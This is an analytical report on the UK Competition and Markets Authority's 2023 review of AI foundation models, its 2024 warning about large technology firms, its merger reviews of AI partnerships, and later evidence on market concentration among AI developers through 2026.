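# The UK Competition and Markets Authority's 2023 report on AI foundation models and how its market forecasts turned out

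## What the September 2023 report said and how it looked ahead

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the United Kingdom's main competition and consumer protection regulator. It is a government department that works independently of ministers and has a statutory duty to promote competition for the benefit of consumers. It can fine firms for anti-competitive conduct, review mergers, investigate whole markets and enforce consumer law. In 2023 it studied foundation models, which are large machine learning models that developers train on vast amounts of data and that can be used for many tasks. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT.

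Developers first pre-train such a model by running hundreds or thousands of gigabytes of text, images or code through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. This takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips and often several weeks. They can then fine-tune the model on a much smaller, better-chosen dataset to improve its behaviour or adapt it to a field such as law. Running the finished model to answer a request (inference) uses computing power every time, so each extra user costs the supplier money, unlike with most software.

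The CMA arranged all this as a value chain. It starts with the inputs, which are computing power (compute), data, expertise and capital. Next comes the upstream level, where firms develop and supply models, and then the downstream markets, where firms use them in products such as chatbots, search engines and office software. A firm that operates at several levels is vertically integrated. Google, for instance, designs its own AI chips, owns data centres, trains models and uses them in its search engine.

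Competition also depends on whether developers keep a model's parameters private or publish them so that anyone can download the model and build on it. The CMA mostly calls models with published parameters "open-source", although "open-weight" is more exact, since the licence may still carry conditions. Meta's Llama 2 was free for most commercial uses, but a service with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence.

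### The review

The CMA launched its review on 4 May 2023, after a government White Paper on AI in March had asked regulators to consider how its principles applied in their own fields. In the launch document, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, and its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, wrote that they also wanted to look at foundation models early. The internet and the smartphone had brought a surge of new companies, and they warned that such periods can end with market power in fewer hands.

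CMA staff gathered evidence from over 70 stakeholders, including model developers, businesses that use models, consumer groups and academics, and read the published research. The CMA published the full report, *AI Foundation Models*, on 18 September 2023. It covers three themes: competition in developing models, the effect of models on competition in other markets, and consumer protection.

The report's scope and sourcing limit how much weight it can carry. The CMA left copyright compliance, data protection and jobs to others, which is reasonable for a competition regulator. Its decision not to assess chip supply in detail is a bigger gap, because much of its argument about compute depends on chips being scarce. It said little more than that Nvidia was the main supplier and that there was a shortage. Most of the testimony is also anonymous, so readers can't tell whether the "some stakeholders"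 who worried about who gets compute first were start-ups, academics or a particular firm's competitors.

### Two outcomes and no probabilities

For each theme, the CMA described a good and a bad outcome and asked what would push the market towards each. In the good outcome for model development, several independent firms compete to make the leading models. Newcomers can get the inputs they need, and developers offer both open and closed models, so others can build on existing models. In the bad outcome, access to inputs narrows until only a handful of firms can create and maintain leading models. Those firms could then have the ability and the incentive to offer only closed models, at unfair prices and on unfair terms.

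In a footnote, the CMA called these "necessarily stylised outcomes" and wrote that "we do not claim that any of these options will materialise". It gave no probabilities or dates and did not say how many firms would count as a handful, so these are not forecasts in the ordinary sense. On a literal reading, no later event could have proved the CMA wrong, because it had described both a competitive market and a concentrated one.

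The report's reasoning can be checked against later evidence. Nearly every worry in it has the form "if A happens, the market will tend to concentrate", so the evidence can show whether A happened and, if it did, whether concentration followed. If A happened and the market stayed open, that counts against the CMA's reasoning, though some other force may have offset the effect. If A never happened, the claim is untested and counts neither for nor against the CMA.

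Even this test can give unclear results, for two reasons. The CMA did not formally define a market and used "market" in its everyday sense, so one can look for concentration among all models or only among the most capable ones, and the answers may well differ. Each outcome also combines several features, and a market with a few leading developers, strong price competition and plenty of open-weight models somewhat behind the leaders would have features of both.

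### The six questions

The CMA argued that developers need compute, data, expertise and capital, and that problems arise when someone can restrict access to them. It could not know how much of each a competitive developer would need in a few years, and it split that uncertainty into six questions.

Up to 2023 a newcomer could pre-train a good model on freely available data, as Meta did with LLaMA and Stability AI did with its image generator Stable Diffusion. But researchers had estimated that developers might run out of high-quality public text within about three years, and sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow were starting to charge for their data. If proprietary data becomes necessary, the danger is that the best of it belongs to firms that collected it in another line of business, such as Google, which owns YouTube. Search companies also hold a web index, a sorted copy of the web,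 and one stakeholder estimated that cleaning raw web data to a comparable standard would cost tens of millions of dollars.

The CMA said that a need for proprietary data would not by itself concentrate the market, because data owners might sell to all developers on equal terms and some start-ups could afford to buy. The effect of copyright law was uncertain. Getty Images and several authors had sued developers, and if they won, training data would become scarcer or more expensive, which would favour firms with their own data. Synthetic data might help developers avoid this problem, but two early studies suggested that models trained on other models' output can deteriorate irreversibly.

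Generality instead affects the market through demand. If one model does most jobs well without customisation, a few models can meet most people's needs, and fewer developers find customers. The CMA also argued that this consolidation could weaken the incentive to innovate. That is less certain, because a few strong rivals competing for the same customers may innovate a great deal. Other stakeholders expected fine-tuned models to keep outperforming general ones at particular tasks, in which case many ordinary businesses could use their own data to make competitive models.

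Most of the other questions arguably depend on whether customers need the best model or only one that is good enough. Sorting customer reviews or writing product descriptions does not require a frontier model. The CMA pointed to Einstein GPT, from the software company Salesforce, as a specialised model that might beat a frontier one at managing customer relations. As long as plenty of buyers settle for less, cheap models limit what the makers of expensive ones can charge, even if the cheap ones never catch up. If most applications come to need or prefer frontier models, and only one or a few developers can build them, the market becomes concentrated. Specialist developers also face more pressure once a general model is good at their own task, because they then have to get closer to the frontier to keep their customers.

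The report found mixed evidence on whether being large or early gives a firm a lasting advantage. An early developer may buy inputs before prices rise, build a brand and gather partners. A large one can spread its costs over many models and learn from users' ratings of its answers. If these advantages are strong and reinforce themselves, the leaders will pull further ahead and the market will become more concentrated. One stakeholder doubted this, arguing that a model's performance is essentially fixed once training ends and that new users bring no benefit to existing ones. Later entrants can also copy what worked and avoid what failed. However, a company with a large user base told the CMA that it had not yet seen diminishing returns from user feedback. The CMA considered it speculative that models might speed up the development of their successors by helping with the code.

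The last question was whether open-weight models would remain a key part of the market. Without them, new developers would lose a cheap way to enter the market, and makers of closed models would face less competition. It was unclear how developers of open models would make money, and one prominent contributor had told the CMA it planned to stop contributing. A firm might also release open models to attract developers and close them later, a tactic the US Federal Trade Commission had warned about that June. However, Meta had just licensed Llama 2 for commercial use.

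### Model size, worked through

The CMA's discussion of model size best illustrates how it reasoned and where its reasoning was loose. By 2023, models had clearly been getting larger. Google's BERT, from 2018, had 354 million parameters by the CMA's figure, while Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, about 1,500 times as many. Developers kept enlarging their models because performance had improved fairly regularly with more parameters, data and compute, a pattern researchers call scaling laws.

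The cost of training a model rises faster than its size. Training requires computation roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, which are the words or fragments of words in the training data. Research that the CMA cites found that developers do best to increase the two in equal proportion, so doubling a model's size means doubling its data, which takes about four times the computation. The CMA gave estimates of about $4 million to train LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, and $100 million for Megatron-Turing. Few firms can spend that much on a single model, and fewer own the computers needed to train one. The rest must rent from a cloud company or become its partner, and the CMA heard that only a few had secured a partnership.

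The two estimates are hard to reconcile, though. LLaMA's developers used 1,400 billion tokens and Megatron-Turing's only 270 billion. By the rule above, training the larger model took about 1.6 times as much computation as training the smaller one, far less than the 25-fold difference in cost. Elsewhere in the report, the CMA put the cost of Google's PaLM at around $10 million, although PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, is slightly bigger than Megatron-Turing. The figures come from different outside sources, and the CMA conceded that training costs are mostly unknown unless developers publish them. The general claim that frontier models were getting expensive does not depend on these figures, since OpenAI had reportedly spent over $100 million on GPT-4.

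Several factors favour smaller models. Inference costs money with every request, so a developer with many users has good reason to want a smaller model. Engineers can remove parameters that contribute little, store the rest as less precise numbers, or train a small model to imitate a large one. In one experiment, a model with 70 billion parameters beat one with 280 billion because it was trained on more data. Some research found tasks on which larger models did worse.

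The CMA also gave some weight to cheap fine-tuning. Researchers had built Vicuna for $300, Alpaca for $600 and Koala for $100, all on top of LLaMA. According to a shorter version of the report, also titled *AI Foundation Models* (2023), LLaMA leaked online in March 2023, and within three weeks the research group LMSYS had turned it into Vicuna and estimated that it reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. LMSYS used another OpenAI model, GPT-4, as the judge and described the test as fun and non-scientific.

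The $300 paid only for fine-tuning. Meta had already paid for the pre-training. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned Meta's model on users' conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI's terms of use forbade using its models' output to develop competitors. The question about open weights therefore matters here too, because cheap fine-tuning keeps the market open only as long as somebody rich keeps releasing strong pre-trained models, a dependence the CMA recognised.

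The claim that size concentrates the market depends on three testable conditions: larger models keep performing better, customers insist on the best performance, and compute stays scarce or expensive. If any one of these fails, smaller developers have room to compete. Half a year later, in its *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024), the CMA found that frontier models were still growing, while small, capable models were also spreading.

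### What the CMA could count in 2023

A later comparison needs a starting point, and the one in the report is thin. The CMA counted 160 known foundation models as of 16 August 2023, using a list that Stanford University maintains. Of these, 68 were open, meaning that anyone could get the parameters. Another 60 were closed in the sense that their developers kept them entirely in-house, and 31 offered limited access, usually through an interface that lets customers send requests without seeing the model. (That makes 159. The table gives no access type for Bark, an audio model from the company Suno.)

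These numbers are a poor measure of who was ahead. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind account for 51 of the 160 models, nearly a third, but 40 of those were in-house models that customers could not buy. The count gives GPT-4 the same weight as an academic proof of concept. It also includes both LaMDA and PaLM 2, although PaLM 2 had replaced LaMDA in Google's chatbot. The total could rise under either of the CMA's outcomes.

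Test scores are a little more informative. On MMLU, a set of questions across 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4, compared with 78.5 for Anthropic's Claude 2, 78.3 for Google's PaLM 2 and 68.9 for the largest Llama 2. Testing conditions varied, but Llama 2, the best open-weight model in the comparison, was clearly behind the leading closed models.

The CMA reported that it had found no systematic information on usage, user numbers or revenue that would show which models led the market. Without market shares based on such data, nobody can calculate how concentrated a market is. Yet the short version of the report cited evidence of "vibrant competition" in model development. That judgement had to rest on the number of developers, the pace of releases and the ability of start-ups to raise money. It may well have been right, but it describes how easily firms could enter the market rather than how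 customers were divided among them.

### The seven principles

Alongside the report, the CMA proposed seven principles in a press release, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*. The principles restate the concerning outcomes in positive form. Each is a condition that, in the CMA's view, makes a good outcome more likely.

| Principle | What the CMA asked for | The harm it had in mind |
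|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Developers and deployers answer for the outputs consumers receive | A misled consumer cannot find out who is responsible, and firms have little reason to fix errors |
| Access | Ready and continuing access to key inputs, without unnecessary restrictions | Firms that control data or compute starve rival developers |
| Diversity | A lasting variety of business models, both open and closed | Only closed models remain, on terms a few firms dictate |
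| Choice | Enough options for businesses to decide how to use models | A business has to take whatever form of access one supplier offers |
| Flexibility | Freedom to switch between models or use several at once | Customers get stuck in one firm's ecosystem |
| Fair dealing | No anti-competitive self-preferencing, tying or bundling | A firm uses its power in one market to win another |
| Transparency | Information about the risks and limits of what models generate | People act on false output because they do not know its limits |

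Five of the seven principles concern competition. The other two, accountability and transparency, come from the consumer protection theme, where the CMA's main fear was convincing but false answers from the models.

None of the principles had legal force. The CMA did "not see them as the finished article" and asked for views. When it confirmed a revised list in its *AI Foundation Models Update paper* (April 2024), it could still only "urge" firms to follow it. Binding obligations came from existing statutes, which cover some of the principles much better than others. Fair dealing largely restates competition law, since a dominant firm that ties products together to shut out rivals already risks a fine. Accountability is partly backed by the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which makes a business that sells digital content to consumers responsible for its quality, whoever made the underlying model.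 Diversity has no comparable backing, because no general rule of competition law obliges Meta or any other firm to keep publishing its models' parameters.

The CMA expected to get stronger powers from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, which was still before Parliament in September 2023. It said that its principles would inform how it used those powers. The bill would let the CMA give a firm "strategic market status" and then set rules for that firm's conduct. To do this, the CMA would have to show that the firm had substantial and entrenched market power, and a strategic position, in a particular digital activity in the UK.

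## The April 2024 warning about large technology firms and the reviews of their partnerships

Seven months after its first report described two possible outcomes for the market, the CMA warned of the worse one. On 11 April 2024 its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, told a conference in Washington that the CMA had been curious when it began this work but that now "we have real concerns", according to a CMA press release that day. In an update paper published alongside the speech, the CMA wrote that the market was developing in ways that "risk negative market outcomes". It published a longer technical report on 16 April.

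The CMA named the firms it was worried about: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, or GAMMAN for short. That makes the warning easier to test than the 2023 scenarios, although the CMA still gave no probabilities.

### What had changed since September

The CMA counted over 330 known models by March 2024, up from 160 the previous August, so the number of models was not the problem. Over 120 had been released since its first report. The other 50 or so were presumably older models that Stanford had added to its list. Among the new releases, 52 were open and 21 closed or limited. Google and Anthropic both claimed to have beaten GPT-4 on some benchmarks, and several companies had released or announced chips to compete with Nvidia's. Much of this was good news, judged by the open questions of 2023.

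The CMA was worried about the companies surrounding the developers. Google had put its Gemini model into its office software, and Microsoft had put Copilot, which partly runs on OpenAI's models, into Windows and Office. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rented developers the computers they used to train their models, and ran the online marketplaces where many of those developers sold them. In March 2024 Microsoft had hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up with its own chatbot. The CMA had also found an "interconnected web" of over 90 partnerships and investments involving GAMMAN firms.

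The count of 90 goes back to 2019 and covers any relationship that either firm publicly called a partnership or collaboration, so a multi-billion-dollar investment and a listing on a cloud marketplace each count once. Most of the deals did not appear to involve a stake of 50% or more. Although the acronym includes Apple, the CMA left Apple's AI investments off the map because it could not confirm that they concerned foundation models. It is hard to say whether 90 is a lot without a similar count for another young industry.

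GAMMAN firms often backed the same developer. Microsoft and Nvidia both invested in Inflection, and Google and Nvidia both invested in the video start-up Runway. A developer with two rich backers can play one off against the other, which helps it stay independent. But the backers also have slightly less reason to compete hard against a developer they've invested in.

### Ability and incentive

The CMA argued that incumbents could steer the market because they owned scarce inputs, such as compute, and the products through which people would encounter AI. It said they also had an incentive to do so, because AI threatened their existing businesses. For example, a search company whose users were taking their questions to chatbots would benefit if those chatbots were its own or worked poorly.

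Foreclosure occurs when a firm shuts rivals out by denying or worsening their access to an input or to customers. Competition authorities that suspect it usually ask whether the firm has the ability and incentive to do this, and then whether the conduct would harm competition. In April 2024, the CMA described what incumbents could do and why they might want to, but it did not reach the question of harm or show that any of them had done it.

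A cloud company could restrict inputs by refusing scarce chips to a rival developer, or by offering them late and on poor terms. This would protect its own models or its partner's. It could also protect another of its businesses, because a start-up without a capable model can't build a competing search engine or office suite. It's less clear that a cloud company would have an incentive to do this, because it makes its money by selling compute, and a developer it turns away may take its budget to another. Refusing is therefore profitable only if the protected business is worth more than the lost sales, and it works only if other cloud companies can't or won't supply the developer. With chips as short as they were in early 2024, that was at least plausible.

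Control over routes to customers can hurt even a rival that has already built an excellent model. People tend to use whatever assistant is already in their phone, search engine or word processor. The owner of that product can pre-install its own assistant, bundle it into the price or make it work more smoothly than anyone else's. The CMA also described a feedback loop in which exclusive access to a leading model strengthens a product, the product generates more data, and the data helps to improve the next model. It accepted that building AI into existing products has benefits. These benefits make the risk hard to police, because putting Copilot into Word improves Word but also makes it harder for other assistants to compete.

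An incumbent can use partnerships to extend both kinds of power to companies it does not own. A young developer needs money, compute and customers, and a GAMMAN firm may be able to offer all three. In return, the GAMMAN firm can gain influence over a company that might otherwise have become a serious competitor. The CMA feared that incumbents would use such deals to "quash competitive threats", even before it was clear the threats were real. It also suspected that firms had structured some deals to stay outside merger law. It said it would worry more if a partner already had power over a critical input or in a market where the models would be used, if the models were highly capable, and if one firm gained influence over the other's decisions.

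How much harm this could do depends on whether the market has "winner-takes-all" features. The CMA had already discussed one of them in 2023, a lead in data that reinforces itself. Another is personalisation: if an assistant learns a user's habits, the user loses that benefit by switching. And if a service becomes more useful as others join it, everyone has a reason to choose the biggest. A small early advantage can then leave one or two suppliers with the whole market. The CMA said some areas where firms were deploying AI already had such features, but it did not say that AI models themselves did. Its evidence on data was still mixed. One stakeholder wondered whether models might learn from users as recommendation systems do, while another said it could not currently retrain its models on user feedback and that doing so would be very expensive.

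### The revised principles

The CMA cut its seven principles to six by merging "choice" and "flexibility", which it concluded had the same aim. The more important changes were about partnerships. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb set out the new wording in *CMA Publishes Update on Its Initial Review Into AI Foundation Models* (2024). Under "access", powerful partnerships and integrated firms should not reduce others' ability to compete. Under "fair dealing", firms should not use partnerships or vertical integration to insulate themselves from competition. The new text addresses corporate relationships directly, whereas in 2023 these two principles had dealt with inputs and with conduct such as tying.

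Stakeholders mostly liked the principles, and nobody who commented on fair dealing asked for it to change. They were less sure about interoperability, the principle that different firms' models and systems should work together. Some doubted that this was feasible for the underlying models, which developers build on different architectures and data. The CMA acknowledged the difficulty but kept its emphasis on easy switching. It had little evidence of how switching worked in practice, since most of the stakeholders it asked had never switched supplier.

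### The case against the warning

Microsoft's spokesman stated the main objection in May 2024, according to Neowin's *Microsoft's partnership with AI startup Mistral avoids probe by UK's CMA*: "Investment and partnership are essential to new players in the AI economy." On this view, the CMA had cause and effect backwards, and the 90 partnerships were how challengers got started. Some of the CMA's own stakeholders were also fairly relaxed, seeing a good diversity of model development and expecting it to last despite some consolidation.

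The CMA conceded much of this. It wrote that partnerships may be "an essential ingredient for the success of independent developers" and that it had to judge each one on its own facts. The disagreement is about terms, because a start-up that needs compute does not obviously need a clause that forbids it to buy compute elsewhere. The best reply is that investors may insist on exclusivity and would invest less without it.

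Early intervention might also deter investors. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* raised this concern even about a case that the CMA dropped, because the decision left firms unsure which deals it might examine next. The largest developer shows no sign of this effect, having raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia while the CMA was still examining OpenAI's ties to Microsoft. This is weak evidence about smaller companies, though, and nobody can count the deals that investors never proposed.

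### Five reviews and one ruling on competition

The CMA had said it would make more use of merger control, and it looked at five deals. Before it can consider competition, it has to establish that a "relevant merger situation" exists. Two businesses must have come under common ownership or control, and the deal must be big enough. In 2024 that meant the target had UK turnover above £70 million, or the two businesses together supplied at least 25% of some good or service in the UK and the deal increased that share. There is also a time limit, normally four months from when the deal is completed or becomes public.

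Control has three levels. The lowest is material influence, where one firm can significantly affect another's commercial policy. The next is de facto control, where it can decide that policy, and the highest is a controlling legal interest. Moving up a level counts as a new merger.

| Deal | Decision | Did merger law apply? | Main reason | Ruling on competition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | 17 May 2024 | No | Microsoft had no material influence | No |
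| Microsoft–Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Yes | Microsoft had in effect acquired a business | Yes, cleared |
| Amazon–Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | No | Anthropic's UK turnover and the firms' combined share of supply were too small | No |
| Alphabet–Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No | Alphabet, Google's parent, had no material influence | No |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | No | Microsoft had influence from 2019 but had not moved up to control | No |

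The CMA stopped none of the five deals, but in four of them it never assessed whether the deal harmed competition, which matters to anyone using these cases as evidence. For instance, it based the Amazon decision on size and did not settle how much influence Amazon had.

Microsoft's partnership with Mistral AI was an easy case for the CMA. As it explained in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), Microsoft had bought €15 million of bonds that would convert into less than 1% of the French developer's shares, and it had no seat on the board. Mistral got most of its compute from other suppliers and could sell its models elsewhere, including through Amazon. The case's lasting importance is in the CMA's reasoning that a contract for compute or distribution might give a cloud company material influence over a developer if it made the developer dependent, for example through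 exclusivity. A partnership could therefore in principle count as a merger even if the cloud company owned no shares in the developer.

Inflection is the only case in which the CMA assessed the effect on competition. According to the summary of its decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, Microsoft hired almost the whole team, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and obtained a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. The CMA treated this as the acquisition of a business because the team could continue its earlier plans at Microsoft. It calculated that Microsoft and Inflection together had over 25% of UK visits to chatbots, counting ChatGPT as a Microsoft product.

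The CMA then cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection because it would remove little competition. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of visits and had struggled to keep its users. Pi's selling point was emotional intelligence, and competitors did not see it as much of a threat. Business customers who had tried Inflection's model found nothing that made it more attractive than the alternatives. This is decent evidence that the hiring itself did little damage. It is less relevant to the April warning, which was mainly about incumbents closing off rivals' access to inputs and customers, because the CMA's review asked whether Microsoft had absorbed a strong rival.

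### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI bears most directly on the warning. By early 2025 Microsoft had invested over $13 billion in OpenAI. It had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of compute, and it held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, but not to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. Microsoft could not appoint anyone to OpenAI's board.

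The CMA opened its review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and then reinstated him within days. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, so the CMA suspected that Microsoft now controlled OpenAI. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI without controlling it. Microsoft learned of the dismissal less than an hour before the public did, and OpenAI's own staff had organised the petition to bring Altman back.

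The CMA did find that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI and used it to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own. Microsoft's hold over compute had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies that used other clouds. In 2023 OpenAI discussed a collaboration with a company whose software competed with Microsoft's. The collaboration did not go ahead after OpenAI raised the idea with Microsoft, though the other company later built a product on OpenAI's technology. The published decision omits many of the details at the companies' request, so outsiders can't tell how much pressure Microsoft applied.

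None of this was enough to bring the partnership within merger law, because Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and the time limit for reviewing that had long passed. In 2019 the CMA saw no reason to investigate because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in the UK. When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, the CMA again declined, reasoning that Microsoft probably already had material influence. By the time OpenAI had become important, the CMA could review the partnership only if Microsoft's influence had increased to control.

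The partnership's falling outside merger law therefore doesn't mean it is harmless, as the CMA said in the decision. The partnership also fits all the warning signs in the April paper: a leading cloud supplier, strong positions in office software and operating systems, highly capable models, and influence over the developer. But the case does not establish that customers or rivals ended up worse off. There is also evidence of OpenAI's independence, since it found new investors, made a deal with Apple and, in January 2025, won the right to get much of its compute elsewhere. The CMA gave particular weight to the compute change, so it might have found the case harder to dismiss a year earlier.

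### How the terms have loosened

The January 2025 deal replaced Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity with a right of first refusal. Microsoft remained the only host for the interface through which other businesses use OpenAI's models. When OpenAI reorganised as a more conventional company in October 2025, the two firms announced that Microsoft would hold about 27% of it and keep its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft would remain the exclusive host of the interface until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI).

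Anthropic had more than one large investor from early on. Amazon had invested $4 billion by March 2024. That November it promised another $4 billion, and Anthropic named Amazon its main partner for training models. Google owned 14% of Anthropic by early 2025, without voting rights or board seats, according to court filings that The New York Times reported. In November 2025 Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

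By late 2025, the partnerships were becoming less exclusive while the financial ties were growing. The leading independent developers were not tied to a single cloud company, which the CMA had feared might happen. Yet four of the six GAMMAN firms had invested in Anthropic or promised to, and three of those four were developing competing models.

### A change of government priorities

British competition policy was changing at the same time. In October 2024 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told investors that regulators, including the competition regulator, had to take growth seriously. In January 2025 ministers replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. The CMA then promised faster and more predictable merger reviews, and in May the government formally asked it to put growth and investment at the centre of its work.

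TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported that critics linked the OpenAI decision to this pressure. The timing looked odd because the formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and closed the next day, according to the CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). But the CMA had already been gathering evidence for 15 months, and the other four reviews had all ended without intervention before the chair left. Politics may have made the CMA less inclined to stretch the definition of control, but the 2019 problem and the new compute terms are enough to explain the result.

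The effect on the CMA's wider AI work is harder to judge. In April 2024 it promised a paper on AI chips and a further update that autumn, but it is unclear whether the update appeared. In March 2025 the government said it would consult on making the material influence and share of supply tests more predictable, after businesses complained that both were too vague. That vagueness also let the CMA look at a €15 million bond purchase and a round of hiring, so defining the tests more narrowly could put more AI partnerships beyond its reach.

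## How concentrated AI development, cloud computing and chips became

Much of the market data that the CMA lacked in 2023 is now available from investors' surveys, payment records and Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, but almost none of it is specific to Britain.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made the three highest-scoring models in the CMA's 2023 comparison, and in late 2026 they still made the strongest models that the public could use. The split of customers' spending among the three has changed a great deal.

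### What businesses pay for

The longest series of estimates comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. In the firm's annual report on generative AI in business, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models that year, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. For 2023, they estimated OpenAI's share at 50%, Anthropic's at 12% and Google's at 7%.

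These shares cover what businesses pay to call models from their own software, and leave out chatbot subscriptions. Menlo surveyed 495 decision-makers at American companies in November 2025 and asked how much of their AI work ran on each model. It then weighted the answers by scale and checked them against published accounts where it could. The dollar shares are therefore adjusted usage shares. The 2023 figures are even less reliable, because Menlo Ventures (2025) gave the same 50% for OpenAI in a mid-year report that measured usage rather than spending.

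The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) measures market concentration. It is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, and it ranges from nearly 0 for a market of countless tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so one firm with 40% adds 1,600, while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800.

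For 2025, the three shares reported individually give 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770. Meta, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller developers share the other 12%, which would add almost nothing if each firm's share were tiny and 144 if one firm held it all. The share not broken down by firm is much larger in 2023, so the bounds for that year are wider.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
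| Google | 7% | 21% |
| Others | 31% | 12% |
| The three named firms together | 69% | 88% |
| Lowest possible HHI | 2,693 | 2,770 |
| Highest possible HHI | 3,654 | 2,914 |

The ranges overlap, so it is unclear from these figures whether the index rose or fell. If four equal firms had shared the 31% in 2023, the index would have been about 2,933, slightly above the 2025 range. But OpenAI lost nearly half its share, mostly to two other large developers, and the three firms' combined share rose from 69% to 88%.

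*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), instead put OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending. The Decoder reported that a16z polled 100 executives at very large companies, who expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each. a16z has invested in OpenAI. Each firm's survey puts a company it has invested in first, which is a good reason to distrust both rankings. But the three companies' combined share is 89% in a16z's 2026 figures and 88% in Menlo's survey, and neither firm has an obvious reason to exaggerate the combined share.

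Menlo also estimated that start-ups earned 63% of business spending on AI applications in 2025, up from 36% a year earlier. The estimate excludes AI features built into existing software, which is how the CMA expected incumbents to win, so it is weaker evidence against the CMA's theory than it appears.

### What payment records add

Ramp, an American company that handles businesses' card payments and invoices, can see what its customers buy. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) points out that Ramp counts how many businesses pay each supplier, however little they spend. Less than 1% of businesses paid Anthropic in mid-2023, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). Anthropic passed OpenAI in April 2026. By October, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to Kharazian's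 *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

These percentages can't go into an HHI because they overlap. Only 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for any AI in October, but the shares paying each company, 44.8% and 40.6%, add up to 85.4%. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is about half of those paying for AI. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026) put the figure at 16% in January, up from 8% a year earlier. A business with two suppliers can shift work to whichever is better or cheaper that month, which is an improvement on the little switching the CMA found in 2024.

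Newcomers can still enter the market, but doing so is expensive. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI grew from 4.1% to 6.3% of Ramp's customers in one month. That summer, PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) had called its Grok model the best value on paper but "the worst place to build", within a business losing more than $6 billion a year. Few entrants could afford such losses. Ramp's figure for Google, 4.5% of businesses in January, is probably too low, because many firms get Gemini with office software they already pay for.

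Revenue also comes mostly from a few customers, which customer counts don't reflect. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers, and most of that 1% are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. Buyers that large can bargain, and the market shares above could move quickly if a few hundred engineering departments switched providers.

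### Revenue

Anthropic's listing documents gave outsiders their first proper look at its accounts. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI told investors that its revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

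These worldwide figures do not show that Anthropic is 70% bigger, because the two companies count revenue differently. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) explained in *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* that Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies as its own revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. OpenAI's figure also includes consumer sales, which make up about half of its revenue. Google does not publish what its models earn, so nobody can calculate market shares for the whole industry from revenue.

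### Six start-ups

In its 2023 report, the CMA listed the money six start-ups had raised as evidence that smaller developers could find investors. It added that nobody knew how the funding would affect the start-ups in the long run. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives the latest valuations of the two that did best.

| Start-up | Raised by September 2023 | What became of it |
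|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $11.3 billion | Was raising money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion |
| Inflection | $1.5 billion | Lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024 and turned to business customers |
| Anthropic | $1.5 billion | Filed for a stock market listing in October 2026 and was aiming for $1.4 trillion |
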